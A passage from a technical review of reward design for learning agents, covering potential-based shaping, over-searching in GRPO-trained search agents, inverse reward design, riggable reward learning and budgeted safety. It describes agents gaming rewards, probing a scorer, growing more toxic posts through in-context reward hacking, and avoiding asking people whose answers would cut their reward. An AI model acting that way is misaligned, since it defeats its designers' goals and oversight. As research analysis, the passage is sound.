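The columns also differ in discount factor, which was 0.99 with the weak bonus and 0.995 with the others, so agents without a bonus performed differently across the three. The deduction helped most where the bonus most often changed the best policy. In the weak-bonus column, the ordinary bonus was faster than the bonus with the deduction, and agents without a bonus ended up with the shortest attempts.

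In another test, agents had to walk along a cliff to a goal. Agents with RND never reached it, and neither did agents with the unnormalised deduction. The theorem guarantees that the deduction preserves the best policy, but not that a learning program will find that policy. Agents with the normalised deduction did as well as those with no bonus.

Lidayan and colleagues object that a bonus for information shouldn't disappear at the end of an attempt, because what the agent learned can help it in the next one. Whether this matters depends on what the agent learns. A patient's diagnosis is of little use for the next patient, so cancelling the bonus at the end of the visit loses little. But the analyser's accuracy matters for every later patient, and an agent whose bonus is always cancelled gets no lasting reward for investigating it.

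*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalised the deduction so that each bonus can be taken back after a chosen delay instead of at the end of the attempt. A delay of zero cancels the bonus immediately, and a delay as long as the attempt gives the original method. Each bonus must be taken back exactly once, and never before it is given.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods in a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge. None of them beat plain RND, and neither did a method that gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training. The researchers' new method did beat it. This method changes the bonus only when it would make the agent prefer an action that the game's own reward doesn't favour, or reject one that it does, so it doesn't need to cancel the whole bonus. The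 exact version of the rule uses the true value of each action, but in practice the agent has only its own estimates, which may be poor in the unfamiliar places where it most needs a bonus.

The potentials can now come from another AI system. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that a potential may change during training without changing the best policy. If the model's estimate of how close a state is to the goal is wrong, the bonus may slow learning, but it won't change which policy is best as long as the final potential is zero.

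### The task's own reward

All these results compare the agent's policy with the best policy for the task's own reward. Forbes and colleagues say that their work mainly concerns tasks whose reward is precisely known and accessible. If that reward leaves out a penalty it should include, the theorems preserve the resulting harmful policy too. A robot that maximises accuracy, with a limit of 100 draws and no penalty for them, scores −9 on the true objective. A potential-based bonus may help it learn this policy sooner, but it will still take all 100 draws.

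Potential-based shaping also doesn't remove a repeatable reward that is part of the task's own reward. If the designer treats the points in CoastRunners as the task, circling in the lagoon remains better than finishing the race, whatever potential is used. The designer has to remove the repeatable reward before the theorem can help.

The designer also cannot supply a missing penalty in potential-based form, because the robot gets the penalty back when the visit ends. Suppose the state includes a count *n* of the draws so far, its potential is −0.1*n*, and there is no discounting. Each draw then loses the robot 0.1. After three draws it has lost 0.3, and the last step returns that 0.3 when the potential goes back to zero.

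The designer could instead leave the final potential at −0.1*n*, which permanently subtracts the harm, as the earlier payoff with a harm counter did. This breaks the rule that Grześ introduced to keep the best policy unchanged, but here the designer needs to change the best policy.

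## Do language-model search agents repeat costly searches?

A language model that can use a search engine is in much the same position as the blood-draw robot. Each search may bring it closer to the right answer, but it also takes time and computing power. Designers often reward such an agent only for its final answer, and agents trained this way search even for facts they already know.

The agent writes its reasoning and a search query. A program runs the search and adds the results to the agent's text, and the agent then searches again or answers. In a typical experiment, the agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, receives three documents per search and can search up to five times per question.

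### How a reward becomes a habit

Designers commonly train these agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The training program has the model attempt the same question several times and gives attempt *i* a reward *R*ᵢ. It then calculates the attempt's advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *m*) / *d*,

where *m* is the average reward in the group and *d* is the standard deviation. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of attempts with a negative one less likely. If two of four attempts earn 1 and the other two earn 0, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

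Everything the model writes in one attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent finds the answer with its first search, searches twice more and then answers correctly, training encourages all three searches equally. If every attempt at a question fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) found that every attempt failed on about 58% of questions at the start of training, and still on 10% after 200 steps.

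The formula also magnifies small penalties, as this reference's own calculation shows. Suppose four attempts all give wrong answers, after 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches, and each search lowers the reward by 0.05. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty of 0.0001 per search would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the penalty. Even a tiny penalty therefore pushes the agent firmly towards not searching on questions it always gets wrong, although it may need to search most on those questions.

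A designer can attach reward to the final answer, to each search, or to the information that a search adds.

### Rewarding only the answer

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a reward that depended only on its answer. They looked for two kinds of over-search: searching when the model could answer from memory, and continuing to search after finding enough evidence. By step 50 of training, the agent searched in almost every attempt. The share of its searches that came after it had enough evidence kept rising and eventually approached 50%.

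The next experiment tested three small open models on seven sets of factual questions, some needing a single fact and others, called multi-hop questions, needing several facts combined. With answer-only rewards, the three agents averaged 2.26, 2.94 and 2.21 searches per question, and searched on every question they could have answered from memory. Redundant searches made up 13% to 16% of searches on average, much less than in the earlier training run. The clearer finding is therefore that the agents searched even when they could have answered from memory.

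The limit of five searches may also hide part of the problem. One agent averaged 3.86 searches on a set of multi-hop questions, so it must often have come close to the limit.

These agents can earn the answer reward only once per question, so the fault in the reward design is that it includes no penalty for searching. The doorman robot likewise checks every guest when there is no penalty for checking.

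Tang and colleagues explain this differently, saying that the agents lack self-awareness and fail to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Their measurements don't establish this, because even an agent that knew exactly what it remembered would have no reason to skip a search that might help and carried no penalty. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the agent to predict whether it can answer each question from memory, then compare those predictions with its searches.

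Verma (2026) describes similar behaviour in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors. The book reports "tool-call spamming" when training lacked behavioural rewards, and a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Rewarding each search

Some designers have deliberately rewarded searching. ReZero (Dao and Le, 2025) rewards an agent for retrying a search, and DeepDiver rewards extra searches. Such rewards make sense if an agent gives up too easily. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a model with seven billion parameters answered 29.1% of questions correctly without searching and 50.2% after learning to search.

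But an agent rewarded for each retry can collect that reward repeatedly. Suppose a retry earns 0.1 and the agent may search five times. An agent that finds the answer on its first search earns nothing extra, while one that starts with four useless queries earns 0.4. The designer would have to limit the reward, or make it depend on the result, to avoid encouraging bad first queries.

### Rewarding what a search adds

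Liang and colleagues score each search by how much its documents help the model produce the correct answer. For search *t*, the score is

*G*ₜ = ln *P*(answer | documents found) − average of ln *P*(answer | random documents).

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The random documents come from searches on other questions, and the second term is averaged over three sets of them. One example asks for the father of the founder of experimental psychology, Wilhelm Wundt. The term is −1.82 with the retrieved documents and −3.54 with random ones, so the search scores 1.72. This means the retrieved documents made each piece of the correct answer, on average, about 5.6 times as probable as the random ones did.

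Liang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this score, despite its name, differs from the information gain that Lindley defined. Information gain covers all possible answers, and an agent can estimate it before searching, whereas this score concerns a single answer that is available only to the training program. The score also compares useful documents with irrelevant ones, instead of comparing the agent's beliefs before and after the search.

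Hu and colleagues prove their theorems for falls in uncertainty, but they too train on something else. They sample several answers from the model, group those that mean the same thing, and estimate the probability of the correct group with and without the retrieved evidence. The reward is

*r*ₜ = ln *p*(correct | evidence) − ln *p*(correct | no evidence).

They made this change because rewarding a fall in uncertainty can also reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose the model gives two answers a 50% probability each. A good document raises the correct answer's probability to 99%, while a misleading one lowers it to 1%. Uncertainty falls by 0.92 bits in both cases. Hu and colleagues' reward, converted to bits, is 0.99 for the good document and −5.64 for the misleading one. For an ideal Bayesian agent with accurate probabilities, their reward would on average equal the expected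 information gain, but a language model's probabilities may be far from accurate.

Neither reward penalizes the search itself, so whether an agent can keep earning rewards by repeating searches depends on what each reward compares. Liang and colleagues include the documents from earlier searches in both terms of the comparison, so a second copy of the same document should add little. But a search that only confirms an answer can still earn a reward. In a two-search version of the Wundt example, the first search finds his father's name and scores 1.52. The second finds the name again and scores 0.74. Liang and colleagues ignore scores between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second score still counts.

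Hu and colleagues' formula always compares having the evidence with having none so, taken literally, it scores a second search that returns the same document as highly as the first. A designer using it would need to keep repeated evidence from earning repeated rewards.

Liang and colleagues did find a repeatable reward, but the agent collected it by adding words to its queries rather than by repeating searches. Their method divides the score by the query's length and adds the result to the advantage of each word in the query. When they left out the division, every extra word earned a bonus, and the agent wrote abnormally long queries. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 43.0% to 40.8%.

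With the division in place, the reward didn't cause runaway searching. On single-fact questions the agent averaged 1.3 searches, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine, which uses nearly the same training without the search score. On multi-hop questions it averaged 2.4, compared with 2.3 for AutoRefine. Averaged over three training runs each, accuracy was 43.0% for the new method and 40.5% for AutoRefine.

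The scores suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the result than Liang and colleagues' conclusion that the agent learns when to search and when to stop. On single-fact questions, the first search scored 1.18 on average and the second only 0.24, which is within the range ignored in training. The agent also learned to write better queries, so it had less need for a second search. Neither explanation requires the agent to weigh the expense of searching, which is not part of its reward.

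### When penalties stop useful searches

A search can also receive a negative score, even when the query is good, if its documents make the correct answer less likely than random documents do. For example, Liang and colleagues' agent searched for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed. The model could already answer 1889 without searching, but the documents mentioned 1887 as well as 1889, which made the correct answer slightly less likely. That search scored −0.24, too close to zero to affect training, but about 27% of all searches scored below −0.5.

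Liang and colleagues multiply these negative scores by 0.1, and the agent settled at about 1.85 searches per attempt. When they used the negative scores at full strength, the average fell during training and levelled off near 1.0. Accuracy was 39.1%, below the 40.3% they measured with no search score at all. They describe this agent as learning to stop searching altogether, although it still averaged about one search per attempt. Removing the negative scores entirely also gave worse results than keeping a tenth of them.

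Tang and colleagues saw a similar result with a fixed penalty for searching. Their agent was less accurate than one trained with answer-only rewards, and training collapsed around step 250 as the number of searches dropped sharply. They call this reward hacking, but an agent may give up useful searches because its reward penalizes searching too heavily, or because training failed to find the best policy for that reward. If the penalty applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, GRPO's division by the standard deviation could cause this training failure even when the penalty is small.

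### Charging only for unnecessary searches

Tang and colleagues' own method, SAAS, tries to charge the agent only for searches it could have done without. The model attempts each question four times without a search engine and four times with one. If at least two of the attempts without it are correct, the training program assumes the model can answer from memory, and each search loses 0.05. If none of them is correct but at least one attempt with the search engine is, an attempt with *N* searches loses

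0.05 × max(0, *N* − *N*ₘᵢₙ),

where *N*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest searches in any correct attempt. In all other cases, searching is free.

Suppose the model always fails without searching. With the search engine, three attempts succeed after 2, 3 and 5 searches, and a fourth fails after 1. The successful attempts receive rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0.85, and the failed one receives 0. The search penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so a failed attempt never receives a higher reward for searching less. Verma likewise recommends making other rewards depend on correctness once an agent starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

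The program repeats these judgements throughout training because the model changes. In Tang and colleagues' first experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. The agent first trains with a reward based on its answers alone, and starts losing reward for unnecessary searches only after it stops improving.

The table compares the result with GRPO training on answers alone. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The last column, calculated for this reference, shows how many additional searches the answer-only agent made for each additional correct answer.

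| Model | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, answer-only | Searches, SAAS | Extra searches per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 | 161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 | 131 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 | 120 |

Whether the extra searches were excessive depends on how many searches a correct answer is worth. The answer-only agents did better on all three models if it is worth 1,000, but SAAS did better on all three if it is worth only 20, the ratio implied by a charge of 0.05. Tang and colleagues don't base the charge on a measured expense such as electricity or waiting time, so their results show how to reduce searching but not how much searching is right.

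SAAS also reduced needless searching without eliminating it. The seven-billion-parameter agent still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, and 6.3% of its searches were redundant. In the same tests, HiPRAG, an earlier method that also penalises unnecessary searches, searched on every question it could answer from memory. But it was slightly more accurate than SAAS, at 49.8%, and averaged 2.19 searches per question.

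Some accuracy losses were larger than the averages. On TriviaQA, a set of mostly single-fact questions, the seven-billion-parameter model cut its searches from 2.26 to 0.56 with no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, a multi-hop set, it cut them from 3.02 to 0.96, and its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy also fell by about three points on two other multi-hop sets. These losses are consistent with too little searching, although the Qwen3-4B model became more accurate on one of those sets while searching less.

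Three variations on the method lowered accuracy. When Tang and colleagues penalized the three-billion-parameter model for searches from the start of training, it averaged 0.95 searches instead of 1.13, but its accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 40.9%. When they decided before training which questions needed searching and never updated those decisions, accuracy was 42.8%. It was 43.1% when they required only one correct attempt out of four to conclude that the model could answer from memory. One success in four may well be a lucky guess, in which case the agent loses reward for searches it needs.

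Requiring three or four correct attempts should make the penalty apply less often, but accuracy was also lower in those settings, at 43.7% and 43.0%. Too little searching therefore can't explain every drop in accuracy in these experiments.

The method also scores searches in hindsight. If one attempt happens to guess correctly after a single search, the others lose reward for checking further, even if checking was sensible given what they had found. The stopping rules discussed earlier avoid this because they are based on the value of a further observation as estimated before the agent makes it.

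### A penalty that flattens out

Hao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *DynaSearcher*, combine a reward for finding the right documents with a penalty for searching too often. Their training questions come with a list of relevant documents and the number of steps needed to reach the answer. On top of the reward for the answer, the agent earns

0.5 × (share of relevant documents found − penalty),

where the penalty for *t* searches on a question with *i* steps is

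max(−0.2, 1 − 0.9^(*t* − *i*)).

For a question with two steps and two relevant documents, an agent that finds both documents in two searches earns 0.5. If it makes a third search, it earns 0.45. After twenty searches it still earns 0.075, because the total deduction approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. The third search lowers the reward by 0.05, while the twentieth lowers it by only another 0.008. The formula therefore discourages the first few unnecessary searches much more than the later ones, even though the real expense of a search doesn't shrink in this way.

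The agent can't earn reward for the same document twice, because this reward depends on the share of documents found. Finding the second document adds 0.25 to the reward, which justifies up to six searches beyond the expected two. The formula also gives a bonus of up to 0.1 for using fewer searches than the question has steps. This could encourage an agent to skip a search, but only if it expects missed documents to reduce its reward by less than the bonus.

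Adding the document reward and the penalty raised the agent's score from 53.9 to 58.9 on the three question sets it had trained on, and from 34.3 to 38.8 on others. The score measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Hao and colleagues added both parts at once, so the improvement may come entirely from the document reward. They also report no search counts, so their results can't show whether the penalty made the agent search less.

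### Rewarding each fact once

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) introduces FactAgent, which records the facts it finds in a separate store. The training program groups facts that mean the same thing and values each group by how often attempts containing it succeed. If *n* attempts contain a fact and *s* of those succeed, its value is

*V* = (*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1) − (success rate of all attempts).

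Suppose three of six attempts succeed, and only those three contain a certain fact. Its value is 3.5/4 − 0.5 = 0.375. The program adds up the values of the distinct facts in the store and compresses the total into the range from −1 to 1 to get a potential. The agent earns reward when the potential rises. If this is the first fact in the store, recording it earns 0.358, of which a fifth goes to the search that found it. Recording it again in different words earns nothing. Because the potential is bounded, the total reward from facts is also bounded, however often the agent searches.

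The final state keeps its potential, so the earlier theorem about preserving the best policy doesn't strictly apply. The agent gets more reward for ending with facts that tend to accompany correct answers, whether or not those facts helped it reach the answer.

The method's only penalty for searching is 0.01 for a duplicate search, so the agent loses no reward for a new query that finds nothing useful. The method also limits the agent to eight steps per question, including the answer, which protects against endless searching more reliably than such a small penalty.

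With the reward for facts, a seven-billion-parameter model gave exactly matching answers to 51.2% of questions, compared with 40.5% when trained on answers alone. The average number of steps fell from about 4.3 to 3.2 during training. Steps include searching, recording facts and answering, and the paper doesn't count searches separately. Since the agent normally has to record a fact and give an answer, 3.2 steps leave only about 1.2 for searching. The paper doesn't test the duplicate penalty on its own, so the penalty may have had little to do with the decline.

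FactAgent also shows why designers may disagree about what counts as over-search. An answer gets no reward if the agent's store of facts is empty, even if the answer is correct. The agent therefore has to look for evidence even on questions it could answer from memory. Tang and colleagues would count that search as unnecessary, but a designer who wants every answer to rest on a document may consider it worthwhile.

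### After training ends

A penalty during training doesn't prevent every harmful loop once a model is in use. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Steinhardt and colleagues (2024) showed that repeated refinement can increase harm without further training. A model's output affects the world, the model reads the response, and it revises its output to do better. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote social-media posts to attract more engagement, and the posts became both more engaging and more toxic. The objective didn't penalize toxicity, so each round gave the model another opportunity to accept more of it in exchange for engagement.

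METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Search counts alone would not reveal this behaviour, because they show how often an agent searches but not what it is trying to find out.

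## What can a designer do when the cost is unknown?

If a designer doesn't know how much a blood draw hurts and rewards the robot for finding out, the robot has to draw blood to earn the reward.

Suppose the robot gets a pain reading after each draw, with an error whose variance equals that of its initial belief about the harm. By the earlier formula for normal distributions, the *n*th reading is worth

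½ log₂( (*n* + 1) / *n* ) bits.

The robot earns 0.5 bits for the first draw, 0.069 for the tenth and 0.007 for the hundredth, and the total has no upper limit. Discovering that each draw does 0.1 units of harm won't stop it, because its reward depends on how precisely it can estimate the harm, not how large the harm is. After a hundred draws, it has earned 3.3 bits and done 10 units of harm.

An agent that maximises the true objective may also cause harm in order to measure it, but it has much less reason to repeat the measurement. Suppose a draw does either 0.02 or 1 unit of harm, with equal probability, and one draw reveals which. With a single patient, the robot does best to guess the diagnosis, since drawing would be worth only 0.34 on average. With two similar patients, testing the first is worthwhile, because the expected total is 1.04 instead of 1. Once the robot knows the harm, it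 draws again only to improve a diagnosis. (The figures for the robot in this section are this reference's own.)

This calculation requires a reasonable starting belief about the harm and a way to observe it. It also lets the second patient's benefit offset the first patient's injury, which a hospital might not accept. A designer may therefore want to learn about the harm another way, or limit it without knowing its size.

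### Inferring the cost from the written reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

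Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the environment she had in mind. A reward is a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as grass or dirt. Let φ̃ be the average number of times the robot meets each feature when it follows the written reward in Alice's environment. The probability that Alice would write this reward, if her true weights were *w*, is proportional to

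exp( β *w* · φ̃ ),

where *w* · φ̃ is the true value of the resulting behaviour and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the likely true weights.

Alice's environment contains no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava has no effect on the result. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change, and it treats the missing penalty as a gap in its knowledge instead of a sign that lava is harmless.

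Maximising the average reward over all the possible weights is the same as using the average weights, so uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample many possible sets of weights and have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. They got more reliable results by taking the worst case separately at each step than by taking it once for the whole route.

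Experiments tested this in small grid worlds. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of the test map was lava. In some versions the robot had a feature that identified lava. In others it received only 50 numbers describing each square, with no feature built to recognise lava. In both cases, the robot that inferred its reward entered lava less often than the robot that took its reward literally. Both robots did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program could mistake lava for a target, and the other robot because its inference became harder when the behaviour it reasoned from depended on the program's labels rather than directly on the 50 numbers.

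Suppose the blood-draw robot's designer tested it in a clinic that allows one draw per patient, with a reward for accuracy and no penalty for drawing blood. Drawing once is the right behaviour for any harm below 0.3, so the robot can infer that the harm is probably below 0.3, but not how far below. In a hospital without the limit, a robot that takes the reward literally would draw forever, while one that plans for the worst case would draw once. If the real harm is 0.001, this caution lowers its score by about 0.19, from a possible 0.99 to 0.80.

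The method can also discourage an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. If the robot couldn't reopen a confirmed file in the clinic, a reward for every confirmation and a reward for only the first would have produced the same behaviour there. In the worst case, a second confirmation is worth nothing, so the robot has no reason to reopen the file. This works only if the robot's list of features distinguishes first confirmations from later ones.

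The designer must know the test environment and supply a range of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. When a feature is new, the method errs towards too few tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a good surprise, such as a giant pot of gold. But the method can allow too many tests if the harm was present during testing and the designer overlooked it. If the designer watched the robot take a hundred draws per patient and kept the reward because nobody had recorded any pain, the robot would treat draws as nearly harmless.

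### Asking a person

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. But an agent whose reward depends on the answers may have a reason not to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while maximising it.

The agent represents a child choosing a career. In a grid of four squares by three, it can step north to collect money, worth 10 if it should be a banker, or south to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 if it should be a doctor. Each step reduces its total reward by 0.1. The father is one square to the west and the mother is two squares to the east. The first parent the agent visits determines which career is rewarded. If it visits neither, the reward for each career is halved.

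Suppose the agent already knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asks, it can earn at most 0.7. If it goes for the money without asking, it earns half of 10, minus 0.1, which is 4.9, but its true score is −0.1 because it should have become a doctor. The parents' answer affects the agent's reward only if it asks.

The table compares this agent with one that is scored by what the mother would say, whether or not the agent asks her. The mother's answer also determines the true score.

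| What the agent knows about the answers | Its own score | Its true score | Score using the mother's hypothetical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Nothing; the answers are independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Nothing, except that the parents agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent knows the mother will say "banker", but it walks over to ask her because only her spoken answer makes the money worth 10. This costly test provides no information, and better knowledge of the answer wouldn't prevent it.

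Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward it should expect to learn, on average. The processes in the first two rows are riggable because the agent can choose whether to ask, or whom. They prove that relabelling the rewards in a suitable way can make any riggable process produce an agent that knowingly does worse by every reward it might learn.

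The process in the third row is unriggable because each parent is equally likely to give either answer. The agent can still influence it by asking the father, who is closer. If the parents disagree, the agent then pursues the wrong career.

An uninfluenceable process avoids both problems. The correct reward is a fact about the environment μ, and the agent's history *h* only provides evidence about which environment it is in:

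P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*).

Here *R* is a possible reward. The fourth row already satisfies this condition, because either parent reveals the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues make the other cases uninfluenceable by using the answer the agent would have received if it had followed a fixed default policy. In the experiment, that policy was to walk straight to the mother.

The same choice arises if the blood-draw robot can ask a nurse how much a draw hurts. Suppose its reward uses the figure on file, which is 0.01 until the nurse corrects it to 0.1. The robot expects to score 0.94 if it doesn't ask and only 0.70 if it does, so it never asks. It then takes nearly five draws on average, for a true score of 0.50. If the figure on file were too high, the robot would have a reason to ask.

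Now suppose the reward uses the patient's actual harm, whether or not the robot asks. If the robot considers harm values of 0.01 and 0.1 equally likely and asking carries no penalty, getting an answer raises its expected score from 0.78 to 0.82. The robot has no reason to avoid asking the nurse, because a truthful answer can only improve its decision.

The designer must specify in advance whose answer counts, what the question means and what the answer would have been under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. If the default estimate of harm is too low, the robot will run too many tests, and if it is too high and the robot cannot ask, it will run too few.

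### Asking before an irreversible mistake

A robot can also ask which action to take, rather than how much harm an action causes. This matters most when a single trial could be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the two actions, so no method of learning by trial and error can guarantee a good result.

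An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), studies an agent that sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks what a mentor would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and its regret is how far this chance falls short of the mentor's.

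The agent must be able to apply advice to similar situations. The researchers assume that if it uses the mentor's action from situation *x*′ in situation *x*, the added risk is at most

*L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

for some fixed number *L*. This isn't enough by itself. They prove that if an agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, there are cases in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as the run gets longer, even though the mentor would always avoid it. The proof divides the possible situations into so many small regions that the agent never asks about most of them. Advice about one region reveals nothing about the next, so the agent has to guess, and many small risks add up.

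The result improves if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random now and then, and also whenever its situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. The weights keep mistakes rare, while the distance rule limits the size of each one. As the run gets longer, total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

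This can take a very long time. If *n* numbers describe each situation and the run lasts *T* steps, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes a run 64 times as long when *n* is 1, and about four trillion times as long when *n* is 10. An agent may need far fewer questions in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

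The 2024 paper covered only avoiding catastrophe and left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible and it cannot start over. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, under similar assumptions and even with infinitely many states. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then acts independently, so an agent that enters "Hell" cannot meet this standard by acting as well as possible afterwards.

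These agents ask a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar, whether or not the answer would raise their reward, so they have no incentive to avoid bad news. They can also learn that an action is dangerous without injuring a patient. The designer can use this approach without knowing the harm, but it requires a competent mentor who is available at every step and a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

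The method errs towards too many questions rather than too many blood draws. But its guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a doctor who orders ten needless tests may order ten as well. The 2025 paper notes that the agent in earlier work by Kosoy could improve on an imperfect mentor, provided that the mentor took only safe actions and sometimes took the best one. That result applies only when the number of states is finite.

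### Penalizing changes or limiting total harm

Designers who can't rely on a mentor and don't know which harms to list can use a side-effect penalty to discourage unforeseen damage. It penalizes differences between the actual state and a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Such a penalty might discourage the agent from breaking a machine that the designer never thought to mention.

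The side effects a penalty covers depend on how it describes the state. Suppose the penalty records only whether the patient's arm is bruised, and the robot loses 0.1 at the end of the visit if it is. The first blood draw bruises the arm and later draws leave it bruised, so only the first one affects the penalty.

| Draws | True harm | Penalty for a bruised arm | Penalty for each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
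| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |

With this bruise penalty and a limit of 100 draws, a robot rewarded for accuracy earns 0.7 for one draw and about 0.9 for a hundred, so it takes all hundred and has a true score of about −9. Applying the penalty at every step while the arm is bruised doesn't help, because the robot then loses as much by standing idle as by drawing more blood. Repairs cause a similar problem. If a robot breaks a vase, glues it together and breaks it again, comparing the final state with the baseline counts only one of the two breakages.

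The designer could add the number of draws to the baseline comparison. The penalty would then work like the earlier harm counter, but the designer would have to know that draws were worth counting. A very broad comparison also penalizes changes the designer wants, such as a cured patient. A baseline penalty can therefore discourage a useful first test and still allow unlimited repetitions.

A hard budget instead caps the total harm. With a budget of 0.5, the robot can't do more than 0.5 units of harm, however faulty its reward is. A limit of five draws gives the same protection only if each draw does at most 0.1 units of harm. If each draw does 1 unit, the limit allows 5 units.

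To be sure of staying within the budget, the robot must stop when the next draw could exceed it. If the budget is 0.5 and the designer knows only that no draw does more than 0.2 of harm, the robot can safely take two draws, because a third might bring the total to 0.6. If the robot can measure the harm after each draw, and each does 0.1, it can take four, because a fifth could still do 0.2. A budget therefore still requires an upper limit on the harm of a single action, and a draw that could kill the patient would exceed any reasonable budget.

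The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises its reward while satisfying safety constraints. Plaut and colleagues discuss two methods, by Liu and others (2021) and by Stradi and others (2024), that guarantee the agent satisfies constraints it doesn't initially know. Both assume that the agent starts with a policy that satisfies the constraints by some margin, observes the safety costs and periodically returns to a starting state. The blood-draw robot has a safe policy, taking no blood, but it can't return a patient to the state before the draw.

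A budget limits the damage from both faults but fixes neither. The confirmation robot still gains by reopening files and will make five round trips if its remaining budget is 0.5. The information robot will also draw until the budget runs out. A robot will test too much if its budget is too large for the benefit, and stop before it has enough evidence if the budget is too small.

The designer can combine a budget with a rough penalty for each draw. If each draw does 0.1 of harm but the designer sets the penalty at 0.001, the robot averages 8.3 draws and has a true score of 0.17. Adding a budget of 0.3 limits it to three draws. It skips the third if the first two agree, and its true score rises to 0.66.

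### A predictor that doesn't act

All the agents above both estimate harm and choose actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the two jobs. Its "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. When a person or another system proposed an experiment, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of different harms, and a guardrail would block the experiment if the risk was too high.

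In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formally argue for the safety of such a predictor. Before training, a program would label most written claims as things that somebody said. An article stating that blood draws are harmless would become a record that its author made this claim. The predictor would separately estimate the probability that draws are harmless, based on all the evidence. This should prevent it from simply repeating reassuring statements.

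The predictor would learn from a fixed set of data, and its training would never reward it for what happened after people used its predictions. New observations could be used only in a later training run. The predictor could still predict the consequences of drawing blood, but unlike the information robot, it would receive no extra reward if someone drew more.

The guardrail uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*. In its general form, it blocks an action if

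log-odds(harm if the action goes ahead) − log-odds(harm if it doesn't) ≥ α,

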